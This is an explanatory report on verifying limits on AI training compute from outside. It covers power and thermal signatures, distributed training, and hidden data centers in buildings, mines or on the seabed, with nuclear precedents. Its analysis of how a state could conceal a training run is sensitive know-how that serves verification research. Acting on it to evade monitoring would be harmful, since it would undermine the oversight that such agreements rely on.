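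Disguising training lowers the detection rate, to 43 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case, though many of the disguises tested also slowed training or made it less efficient. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that classifying a state's computing work from its power use would probably be difficult, but more feasible with temporary access to its code. The newer experiments justify more optimism about sensors close to the chips, but do little to change that judgement for an agency without access.

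### What an agency could learn from outside

Satellites with thermal cameras might show that a site is running well below capacity. They are unlikely to show the rhythm of training, because coolant, metal and air smooth out changes in heat that last only a second. Steady heat over several weeks would be consistent with either a long training run or a busy inference service.

**Grid sensors** could show more if an agency could get one close enough to the site. Wasil and colleagues suggest obtaining grid data through espionage or using devices that measure activity on the grid. A fast sensor on the site's own power line would take the same measurements as the simulated meter. Farther away, the site's power swings would be a smaller share of the measured load. A 28 MW swing is only about 0.003 percent of the load on a 1,000 GW grid.

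Utilities have a much easier task because they know where the large sites are and own the sensors beside them. The US Department of Energy describes a technical report on how well existing measurement systems can detect oscillations from AI data centers. The report is meant to protect nearby power plants, but a cooperative utility could use the same readings to help a monitor.

**Signals interception** could reveal how much data enters and leaves a site, and when. Encryption would usually hide the content, and most traffic between chips never leaves the building. Baker and colleagues propose devices that would record this internal traffic and check it against the work the site's operator has declared, but someone would have to install them on site. There seems to be no published test of whether traffic intercepted outside a data center can distinguish training from inference.

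Interception can also capture what people say, such as an engineer's message mentioning a training run, its start date or the number of chips. Such a message could be more valuable than any power reading, but the agency would have to check whether it was true. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of this kind of intelligence work as unclear.

### What no outside sensor measures

The errors in all the inputs to an estimate of total FLOP multiply together. As an example, we assume that the hypothetical site with seven towers runs for 90 days.

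| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Nvidia B200 |
| H100-equivalents, with the factor of 1.4 | 65,000 | 295,000 |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit, twice as fast |
| Utilization | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Total | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The high figure is 15 times the low one, and a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP lies between them. Both figures also apply only if the whole site worked on a single model. If it split its computing equally among ten models, each training run would be a tenth as large.

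Even a perfect power meter would not settle the matter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

**power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead**

The energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and the values it multiplies. The operator controls all of these, so the same power reading can come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little. Using measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work would be compatible with a power meter's readings, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. In the worst case the share was 116 percent. It can exceed 100 percent because hidden work can use a faster format than the declared one. One actual schedule hid work equal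 to at least 41 percent of that full-speed capacity.

The share fell to 5.9 percent under the strictest extra conditions considered, which include the right to rerun the declared work and so require cooperation. If the same share held for 100,000 H100s over 90 days, the meter could still miss about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

These sensors also cannot identify the model or its purpose, because a medical model and a cyberattack model can require the same chips, power and time to train.

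## Small clusters and training spread over many sites

Satellites, thermal cameras and power meters work better on large sites than on small ones. A developer with 10,000 chips could put them in one building, where the cooling plant might reveal them, or in a hundred smaller ones. The smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings, but they have to exchange data over long distances, which makes training less efficient.

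### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of four sizes and assume about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The table's last column adds the training each site could do in a year at 40 percent utilization.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | US commercial buildings with such equipment | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Hardly any | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
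| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 3 percent of those up to 18,500 square metres | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3 percent, with 19 percent of floor space | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | Packaged units on 43 percent, with 58 percent of floor space | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

A 10 MW site has tall rows of cooling towers on the ground. Manufacturers' standard designs for 1 MW sites have no towers, only chillers in long boxes on the roof or beside the building. A 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container with two to six cooling units, whose outdoor condensers look like those of a shop or office.

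The building statistics explain the bottom row of the table better than the row above it. About 2.5 million American commercial buildings have packaged air conditioners, so seeing one is no reason for suspicion. But among smaller buildings, central chillers are about as rare as cooling towers, at 3 percent each, so the percentages alone don't explain why a chiller would be so much less suspicious than a cooling tower.

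The 10 MW site is unusual because it has so much cooling for its floor space, and a 1 MW site can be unusual for the same reason. If 10,000 H100s fit in 2,000 square metres, 1,000 fit in 200, and their chillers could cool an office block of very roughly 10,000 square metres. An agency could look for that mismatch, but it would not see one if the cluster took up part of a hospital.

The electricity use of small clusters is not distinctive either. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that at most 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW and that 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW. They gave no figure for 1 MW, so Koopmanschap and Barten can only place the number above that size between 1,325 and 30,000. These counts leave out hospitals, supermarkets and refrigerated warehouses with a similar load. The United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial customers, among which a steady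 0.1 MW load would not stand out.

Koopmanschap and Barten's verdicts on three search methods, for sites that nobody is trying to hide, are as follows:

| Method | What it requires | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | No cooperation | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Access to airspace | Works | Works | Works partly | Fails |
| Electricity records | Help from utilities | Works | Works partly | Works partly | Fails |

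If the owner actively conceals the site, all three methods are rated as partly effective for sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents and as failing for sites of 10,000 or fewer.

Satellites are the only one of the three methods that an outside monitor can rely on, and their rating drops straight from "works" to "fails" as clusters get smaller. That drop is based on Joshua Clymer's classifier, which missed all four small sites in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better than the classifier, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study can show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not that it is impossible below that size.

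The limit is also on heat, so the computing power it corresponds to depends on the chips. The Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia need about 2,100 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a site with 10 MW of IT power would hold only about 4,800 H100-equivalents, so satellites might find a Chinese site with half the computing power that the table suggests.

Much AI training uses less than 10 MW. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reported that the run would use 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 cabinets for about three months and take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cabinets hold 792 chips, equivalent to about 1,800 H100s, and draw about 1.3 MW, excluding cooling.

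The training run for Marin's 535 billion parameter model is nearly three times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and it uses hardware that satellites would probably miss. The project published its progress live, so nobody had to search for the run, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

### Why training chips usually sit together

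In ordinary training, groups of chips have to combine their results at every step. Each group sends a gradient, a list of the small changes to the model's parameters that would reduce its errors. The gradient is about as large as the model, or 200 gigabytes for 100 billion parameters at two bytes each.

If the groups are at different sites, the average traffic at each site is:

**traffic = data per exchange ÷ (steps between exchanges × seconds per step)**

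Exchanging 200 gigabytes (1,600 gigabits) at every 10-second step requires 160 Gbit/s in each direction. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train this way at a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s.

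In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, that exchanges data much less often:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. The sites share the total change in their parameters.
4. The average of those changes updates the common model, and the cycle starts again.

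According to Epoch AI, Douillard's group found only a small loss of performance with up to 500 steps between exchanges. For the 200-gigabyte example, the traffic falls in proportion:

| Steps between exchanges | Average traffic in each direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 160 Gbit/s |
| 30 | 5.3 Gbit/s |
| 100 | 1.6 Gbit/s |
| 500 | 0.32 Gbit/s |

Many offices have a connection that can carry 0.32 Gbit/s. At that rate, the site would still send about 3.5 terabytes a day and receive as much, which is a lot for a small office but not for a company that backs up its files online. Developers also compress the data that sites exchange, which can reduce the traffic far below the figures in the table.

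An agency that intercepts the traffic usually sees only its volume, timing and route, because the contents are encrypted. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, rates the effectiveness of monitoring by internet providers as very low against both states and private groups. He leaves open whether some method of detection could work, but thinks the evader has the advantage.

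Training also causes much smaller swings in power use at a small site. If the power use of 50,000 H100s swings by 28 MW, that of 100 H100s swings by only 56 kW, which would be hard to pick out on a power line that also supplies lifts and air conditioners.

### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) describes two ways to spread a training run over many sites. A large company can link several of its own clusters, or many contributors can pool their chips over the internet.

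Large companies already split training among data centers on a modest scale. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart. Both examples come from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, which also outlines a much larger run that would use a total of 10 GW at 23 sites.

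The sites in that sketch exchange data at every training step through 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Each link carries 6 million Gbit/s, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

A run like this would be no harder for satellites to find, because even the smallest site would have 300 MW. The sites of 5,000 H100s that Scher and Thiergart warn about are much harder to monitor, because each would be just below the size that satellites reliably find. Twenty of them would hold 100,000 chips.

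Runs over the public internet are much smaller. The largest that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 took between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin et al., 2026) describes the best-documented newer run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links and was open to anyone with suitable hardware.

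*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that at most 20 copies of the model trained at once and exchanged data every 30 steps. Rahman adds that compression made the exchanges 146 times smaller with negligible loss of quality, and that the chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing.

Lidin and colleagues found the model broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. But one of those was Llama 2, released in 2023, so the model was well behind the best models of 2026. The training run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the lowest threshold proposed for a ban.

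Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by an advocate of the approach, calls the 72-billion-parameter run a record by parameter count. The run may not be a record by computation, given the top of Epoch AI's range. The article also reports that in June 2026 the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of mixed chips, including consumer gaming cards. The model is small, but the run matters for chip accounting because such accounting usually leaves out gaming cards.

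### What dispersal costs

Training on separate copies wastes computation because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of several good copies isn't always a good model. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computation, or a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same factor, the loss is:

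**loss factor = 1.5^(log₈ of the number of sites)**

This gives about 1.8 for 20 sites, 2.5 for 100 and 6 for 10,000. So 10,000 H100s spread over a hundred containers would be equivalent to about 4,000 in one building. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, since nobody has tried training across thousands of sites.

Infrequent exchanges can also harm a model's performance more than the early DiLoCo results suggested. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on eight simulated sites with slow connections. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 18.7 with exchanges every 100 steps to 22.7 with exchanges every 500 steps and 28.2 with exchanges every 1,000. Larger models seem to be harmed less, but a monitor should treat 0.32 Gbit/s as a low estimate for uncompressed traffic.

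Rahman, who works at MIRI, combined results like these in a simulation of an evader with slow internet connections, sites of no more than 16 H100-equivalents each, and about two years to train. The table shows his estimates of the hardware cost of reaching three common thresholds, and the size of an efficient central run that would produce an equally good model.

| Threshold reached | Cost of hardware | Central run of equal quality |
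|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last column falls behind because a small site has room only for a small model, and training a small model for longer brings diminishing returns. Rahman considers this column too pessimistic when the effect is modest, since developers often choose smaller models to reduce running costs.

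His figures imply that the $3.8 billion buys about 75,000 H100s. On the same assumptions about number format, utilization and time, a single cluster could reach 10²⁶ FLOP with only about 2,000 H100s, drawing 2 to 3 MW. Satellites would probably miss that cluster too. An agency that relies on satellites should therefore worry more about single sites with a few thousand chips than about thousands of tiny ones. An evader would have reason to use tiny sites mainly where every larger cluster must be registered and inspectors look for unregistered ones.

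### How far it might scale

Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and the largest ordinary runs about 5-fold. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts the trends will continue, because volunteers are unlikely to contribute enough chips.

Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow by 30 to 3,000 times, but probably won't reach the frontier this decade. It bases this on comparisons with networks of very different sizes. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

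That is only partly reassuring for an agency that monitors a state, because a government can buy its own chips and assign its own engineers instead of relying on volunteers. The loss of efficiency and the supply of chips are more relevant limits.

Rahman is confident that distributed training can exceed the thresholds in existing laws and proposals, but much less sure of his figures above 10²⁶ FLOP. The experiments behind his efficiency estimates used models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. He extrapolates to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumes, in the evader's favour, that the evader has enough good training data and that every site finishes its work on time.

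Other researchers are unsure how soon this will matter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Scher and Thiergart think even modest progress could force verifiers to use very invasive monitoring. The RAND study by Baker and colleagues covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, but it includes searching for large, decentralized collections of chips among verifiers' tasks.

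### What many sites still expose

Dispersal makes each site less conspicuous, but it gives an agency more sites to find. If the agency has a chance *p* of discovering any one of them, and the discoveries are independent, its chance of discovering at least one of *n* is:

**chance of at least one discovery = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If the agency has a 1 percent chance of finding each site, its chance of finding at least one is 18 percent for 20 sites, 63 percent for 100, and more than 99.9 percent for 1,000. In practice the discoveries would not be fully independent, because sites with the same design and security could all escape notice for the same reason. Rahman also warns that a regulator who finds one site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger training run.

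**Staff** are the most promising source. A single data center can run with a small, closely watched team, but hundreds of sites need people to rent space, install servers and replace broken parts. Meta had about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours when training Llama 3.1. At that rate, 75,000 chips spread over thousands of places would have about 36 failures a day. Software can work around a failed site for a while, but someone eventually has to repair it or abandon it.

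Any of these workers could report what they know, but Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective only against private groups and gives them a low rating against states. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would reward people who report illegal chip exports, but coming forward would be much harder and more dangerous for a technician inside a rival state.

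Spreading a training run over many sites increases purchases, because the run needs more chips and every site needs its own servers, cooling and connection. Rahman thinks spending of hundreds of millions of dollars by private firms in a market economy is easy to detect, but this helps little against a government that buys from its own chipmakers.

If an agency has already found one site, the addresses with which that site regularly exchanges data may lead to the others, or to a server that coordinates them. The agency would have to trace those connections before it revealed what it knew, because newer versions of DiLoCo can continue training after losing some sites.

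A training run needs chips however widely its owner spreads them, but chip accounting is too imprecise to help detect smaller runs. Even the 75,000 H100s in Rahman's most expensive case are only about a ninth of Epoch AI's middle estimate for chips smuggled into China. The few hundred chips needed for 10²⁵ FLOP would fall well within that estimate's margin of error.

Most of Rahman's other recommendations need consent or new rules. He favours a chip registry with location checks, short-notice inspections, and a registration rule based on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. He estimates the memory rule would raise the cost of a hidden 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half. He concedes that no single measure would stop a determined state.

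### Sixteen chips at a satellite company

Some militarily useful AI needs so little hardware that even a perfect search for clusters would not detect it. CNBC reported in 2026 that Chang Guang Satellite Technology, the Chinese company that operates the Jilin-1 satellites, had trained a set of models on 16 Nvidia A800 chips. The models, called CGEarthEye, analyse satellite images.

In *CGEarthEye*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used 16 A800 chips for 150 days to train five models with 22 million to 1.1 billion parameters on 15 million images. The models can detect objects, classify scenes, outline features and spot changes between images. The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. The 16 chips equal about five H100s.

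At 40 percent utilization, the chips would have done about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues would require runs above 10²² FLOP to be declared and would ban runs above 10²⁴. This work would have to be declared if it all counted as one run, but the same chips would need about 16 years to reach the ban. The hardware fits in two servers and draws roughly as much power as a few electric ovens, so satellites, grid sensors and customs analysts could not be expected to notice it.

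The military connection is partly documented. According to Clubic's *Seize puces NVIDIA ont entraîné l'IA d'un satellite acheté par l'Iran*, Chang Guang wrote in a stock exchange filing that the technology is essential to building a worldwide database of key military targets. Iran's Revolutionary Guards bought the TEE-01B satellite and used it to watch American bases before and after Iranian strikes in March 2026, according to leaked Iranian documents obtained by the Financial Times. CNBC says the satellite came from Chang Guang, but the Financial Times named a different Chinese builder. China's foreign ministry denies the reports.

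The link between the model and the strikes is much weaker. Business Today notes that it is unclear whether CGEarthEye processed the images from March. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* adds that CNBC did not show that the satellite used any AI. The satellite and the model are separate products, so a customer who bought one did not necessarily receive the other.

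The case is not clear evidence of smuggling either. Nvidia could legally sell A800s to commercial but not military customers in China for part of 2022 and 2023, and nobody has established when Chang Guang got its chips.

CGEarthEye also provides little evidence about whether a state could secretly train a frontier model. Grok 4 took roughly 20,000 times as much computation, and a model that recognizes aircraft in photographs can't write software or plan an attack. A compute limit is meant for large general-purpose models and would not apply to this one. A ban on military image analysis would cover it, but a monitor could not enforce that ban by looking for chips. Outsiders know about the 16 A800s because Chang Guang's engineers listed them in their paper, along with the processors, memory and network connections.

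## Large data centers that are deliberately hidden

A state could also keep a large cluster in one place and try to stop outsiders from recognizing it. It might put the cluster in a mine or cavern, on the seabed, or in a building that looks like a factory. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) is the most detailed public analysis. It is mainly about the seabed but also compares it with the other two options.

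### The heat has to go somewhere

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. A site with 100,000 H100s would give off about 150 MW for as long as it ran, wherever it was. The air or water needed to carry that heat away is:

**flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity per cubic metre × temperature rise)**

The site would need about 8,300 cubic metres of air a second if it warmed the air by 15 °C. If it used water instead and warmed it by 10 °C, it would need 3.6 cubic metres a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool every 12 minutes. Cooling towers need less water because they evaporate it, but they would still use more than 5,000 cubic metres a day.

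Rock is a poor heat sink for an underground data center of this size. In 90 days the site would release enough heat to warm 26 million cubic metres of granite by 20 °C, but heat travels only a few metres into rock in that time. It therefore needs shafts, pipes or cooling towers to carry the heat outside. The owner can choose where the heat comes out, but a monitor who knows the size of the cluster can estimate how much heat to look for.

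### An ordinary-looking industrial building

Teague and colleagues consider a disguised industrial building the easiest of the three options for a state that wants to hide a large data center. Servers arrive in ordinary shipments, workers come and go without attracting attention, and the construction site looks like many others.

Planning records may not help much in finding hidden data centers, because lawful developers also use vague descriptions. A Tom's Guide article on unannounced data centers lists "Light Industrial" and code names such as "Project Nova" among the terms in American planning records. A vague permit is therefore weak evidence that a state is breaking an agreement.

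The cooling equipment and its round-the-clock heat are harder to explain away. An agency can also check whether the building's activity fits its supposed business. An aluminium smelter that draws 150 MW makes roughly 90,000 tonnes of metal a year, so about ten loaded trucks should leave every day, and about twice as many should arrive with raw material. A data center ships almost nothing, so a supposed smelter that gives off heat without that truck traffic deserves a closer look. But the comparison is useless if the state admits the building is a data center and lies only about the chips inside.

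### Mines and caverns

Some companies already run data centers underground. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, describes them as an expensive niche for customers who want protection from disasters or attack, and says that recent drone strikes on several Amazon data centers have increased interest. A company may therefore build underground for protection rather than to hide a training run.

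Digging a new cavern produces a lot of rock. At the density that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 100,000 H100s need about 20,000 square metres of floor. A cavern of that area with a 6-metre ceiling has a volume of 120,000 cubic metres, and rock takes up about 50% more space once broken. Removing it would take around 12,000 truckloads of 15 cubic metres each, not counting rock from tunnels and rooms for the cooling plant. Satellite images can show the trucks and the growing heap, but both are normal at a working mine, and a disused mine might need little new digging.

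Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use geophysical instruments to detect underground construction. These instruments belong to a field called measurement and signature intelligence (MASINT), which includes readings of ground vibration. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that such instruments would do better than satellites at small sites, since an owner can suppress the signals the instruments rely on. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the smallest site the instruments could find.

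Once the data center is running, an agency can look for warm air at the shafts, warm water downstream, and a power supply too large for the mine. Teague and colleagues raise the possibility of an off-grid site with its own power plant, but a gas-fired plant large enough for this cluster would roughly double the site's waste heat and need a pipeline or constant fuel deliveries.

### 100,000 chips on the seabed

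An underwater data center consists of sealed pods on the seabed, with a cable to shore for power and data. Seawater carries the heat away, so the site has no chillers or cooling towers to photograph.

The underwater pods built so far are small. Microsoft ran one off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020, with 864 servers drawing 240 kilowatts. The Chinese company Highlander has placed two commercial pods off Hainan, with about 400 servers each.

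Teague and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 70 MW by themselves, or about 150 MW with servers and network switches. Denser chips could bring the total to 200 MW. At 2 MW per pod, the cluster would need 75 to 100 pods, covering 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. No one has independently verified a fully submerged 2 MW pod, and 1 MW pods would double the number needed. Supplying the electricity is less of a problem, because existing submarine cables carry far more than 200 MW.

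**Warm water** would rarely give the cluster away. Its effect on the sea's surface temperature is roughly:

**warming = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)**

Teague and colleagues consider a case that favours the monitor, in which a 200 MW cluster is 100 metres wide and its heat mixes into only 10 metres of water. A current of 0.17 metres per second would limit the warming to 0.3 °C, which is no more than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C found even in calmer ocean basins. Coastal currents are usually much faster, and at 0.5 metres per second the warming would be only 0.1 °C.

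In a lake or sheltered bay, the same method gives a warming of 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which would be much easier to detect. Thermal satellites are therefore worth using over calm water. They have tracked the warm plume from a South Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant is about 30 times as powerful as the cluster and releases its water at the surface from a single point.

SatVu's HotSat-2 takes sharper images, but it can't correct for water vapour in the air the way satellites that measure sea temperature do. Those satellites compare two infrared wavelengths, and HotSat-2 records neither of them.

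**Sound** is somewhat more promising. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, so at 100 or 120 cycles per second. In shallow water the sound fades approximately as follows, in decibels:

**level at the sensor = level at the source − 15 × log₁₀(distance in metres)**

Teague and colleagues estimate a source level of 127 to 147 decibels and assume that a sensor needs about 75 decibels to detect the hum. The formula gives a detection range of 3 to 60 kilometres, but they consider 5 to 20 kilometres more realistic because the seabed absorbs sound over long distances. The estimate is rough because nobody has measured a cluster of this size. An error of 15 decibels in the source level would change the range tenfold.

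The US Navy's listening network can detect submarines hundreds of kilometres away, but it depends on a layer of deep water that carries sound unusually well. Today's underwater data center pods are at most about 36 metres down, so a monitor would probably need sensors within the coastal state's territorial sea, which extends 22 kilometres from shore, and would risk being caught placing them there.

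A hum is also hard to trace to a data center, because ships, offshore platforms, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same tone, and a single offshore wind turbine can be louder than the whole cluster. To confirm a suspicion, an agency would need something like a small underwater vehicle with sonar, which can map several hectares in a few passes, though an alert navy could detect it. Teague and colleagues think an agreement would have to permit such surveys explicitly, which takes them outside national technical means.

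A monitor has the best chance of detecting this cluster by watching ships and shipyards. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables the cluster needs. Most carry transponders that broadcast their position. If a ship switches its transponder off, radar satellites can still detect it, even at night and through cloud. Analysts already find sanctions evaders this way, by looking for ships that appear in radar images but don't broadcast a position.

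The pods need pressure-resistant steel hulls. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards could make the pods. Satellites already image many such yards. An order for 100 large steel cylinders would be visible, although an analyst might mistake them for submarine sections or storage tanks. Monitoring shipyards could also become less useful if companies start to mass-produce pods for commercial use.

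### Repairs under water

Large training runs break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 a day, or one every half hour.

On land, a technician can often fix a faulty optical link by reseating a plug or cleaning dust off a fibre, but nobody can do that in a sealed underwater pod. Microsoft's pod lost under 1 percent of its servers in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. But it contained no AI chips, and Teague and colleagues note that its dry nitrogen atmosphere would not prevent failures in the optical links that connect such chips.

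The 419 interruptions somewhat overstate the difficulty, since Meta's report on the model says that software handled nearly all of them and only three needed significant manual work. But software can work around a broken server only while there are spares. If each interruption permanently disabled one server of eight chips, the larger cluster would lose about a third of its servers in 90 days. The true loss would be much smaller, because many faults disappear after a restart. A government could pay for enough spare servers and connections to finish a run, although Teague and colleagues expect severe delays even then.

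The alternative is to raise pods for repair, which requires crane barges to return repeatedly to the same place. This would give an agency that missed the construction another chance to find the site.

### Why a hidden site would probably be on land

| Site | Visible during construction | Visible during operation | Visible during maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking building | Cooling and power equipment, often near the end | Heat, steady power use, little freight | Server deliveries that look ordinary |
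| Mine or cavern | Excavated rock, new shafts, power lines | Warm air or water at the outlets | Traffic at a few entrances |
| Seabed | Shipyard work, cable-laying ships, crane barges | Hum at close range, warmer water in calm places | Ships that return to the same spot |

Teague and colleagues rank the seabed as the least likely of the three. An underwater cluster might be almost invisible while it runs, but building it takes rare ships and shipyards, and repairing it is very hard. A land site is easier to detect once it is running because its heat has to come out somewhere visible, but they expect the easier construction to outweigh that disadvantage.

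Their ranking is a judgement, because they model the heat and sound of the underwater cluster but make no similar calculation for a mine or a disguised factory. It still seems right, because on land a state can use contractors and technicians it already has. An agency with a limited budget should spend most of it on monitoring land sites and a smaller share on monitoring the cable ships.

### How Natanz and Fordow were found

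Iran's two secret uranium enrichment plants are useful precedents because American intelligence found both without access to the sites. The plants were partly or wholly underground, and Iran had not reported them to the IAEA.

| | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| Construction began | About 2000 | 2002–2004, then again in 2006 |
| US intelligence became suspicious | About late 2001 | 2006 |
| It was confident of the purpose | By mid-2002 | Early to mid-2009 |
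| The public learned of it | August 2002 | September 2009 |

At Natanz, satellite images and purchasing records made American analysts suspicious a year or two after construction began. According to Lewis (2007), who summarizes reports by the journalist Mark Hibbs, the United States gave the IAEA the site's exact coordinates in mid-2002. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the site in August but wrongly called it a fuel production plant. In December an independent analyst, Corey Hinderstein, publicly identified it as a centrifuge plant.

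It is unclear what part human sources played at Natanz. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* says many people believe Israeli intelligence gave the opposition group its evidence, but that would not explain where Israel got it.

The timing of the images also helped. That December, a State Department spokesman said they showed a service road and perhaps three large structures below ground level, and that workers were already covering some of the structures with earth (Carnegie Endowment, 2003). Images taken a few months later might have shown only a field with a road.

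Fordow took longer to identify, although the agencies expected Iran to build a second plant after Natanz and were looking for it. Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site* reports that satellites showed telltale digging at a mountain near Qom. Ghosh's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* reports that the CIA noticed in 2006 that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery there. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, said the agency had known about the site for three years but reached high confidence that it was a nuclear plant only in 2009, using several sources.

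One of those sources may have been Alireza Akbari, an Iranian whom Tehran later executed as a British spy. He told British intelligence about Fordow in 2008, according to a New York Times report relayed by Iran Daily's *MI6 Iranian spy disclosed Fordo and Fakhrizadeh*. Britain has never confirmed that he worked for it. Ynet's *Revealed the biggest nuclear secret* says Western agencies had seen the digging in satellite images but thought it was a storage facility.

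Ynet's account is hard to reconcile with Panetta's claim that the CIA had known for three years. Both could be true if the CIA knew in 2006 that something important was inside the mountain and learned later what it was. In that case, satellites would have found the site and human sources would have helped explain its purpose. For AI, Baker and colleagues similarly count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work among their six main layers of verification, and satellite images only as a supplement.

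A large cluster should be easier to notice than Fordow. The plant's centrifuges probably needed less than 1 MW, so 100,000 H100s would give off more than a hundred times as much heat. But an agency would have less time to find the cluster. Fordow was still under construction when Iran declared it, three years after the CIA became suspicious. In three years, 100,000 H100s could complete three successive training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP each.

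Nuclear inspectors could also take samples once they knew where to look. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) explains that enrichment can leave chemical traces in the environment. It adds that the IAEA once judged sampling over wide areas too expensive, but that the task is easier when other intelligence points to a region. AI chips leave no such traces, so an agency without access would still have to investigate further after finding the right building.

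Older IAEA safeguards missed some nuclear sites, but according to Baker, every weapons program behind those sites was discovered by other states or abandoned before it produced a weapon. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it may not carry over to AI, because a data center can finish training a model within months of opening.

### A site that is finished before anyone looks

Much of the evidence at both Iranian plants came from their construction. If a state finishes a hidden data center before monitoring begins, an agency never sees the excavated rock, the cable ship or the cooling units on a truck. Teague and colleagues call this the main limit on satellite monitoring of underwater sites. A cable laid before an agreement took effect looks like any other cable, or isn't visible at all.

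Archived satellite images can later reveal some of a hidden site's construction history. Iran told the IAEA that work on the Fordow plant began in the second half of 2007 (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). But Brannan (2009), in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, compared archived commercial images and found no construction on 10 June 2006 and clear activity by June 2007, so work began earlier than Iran had said.

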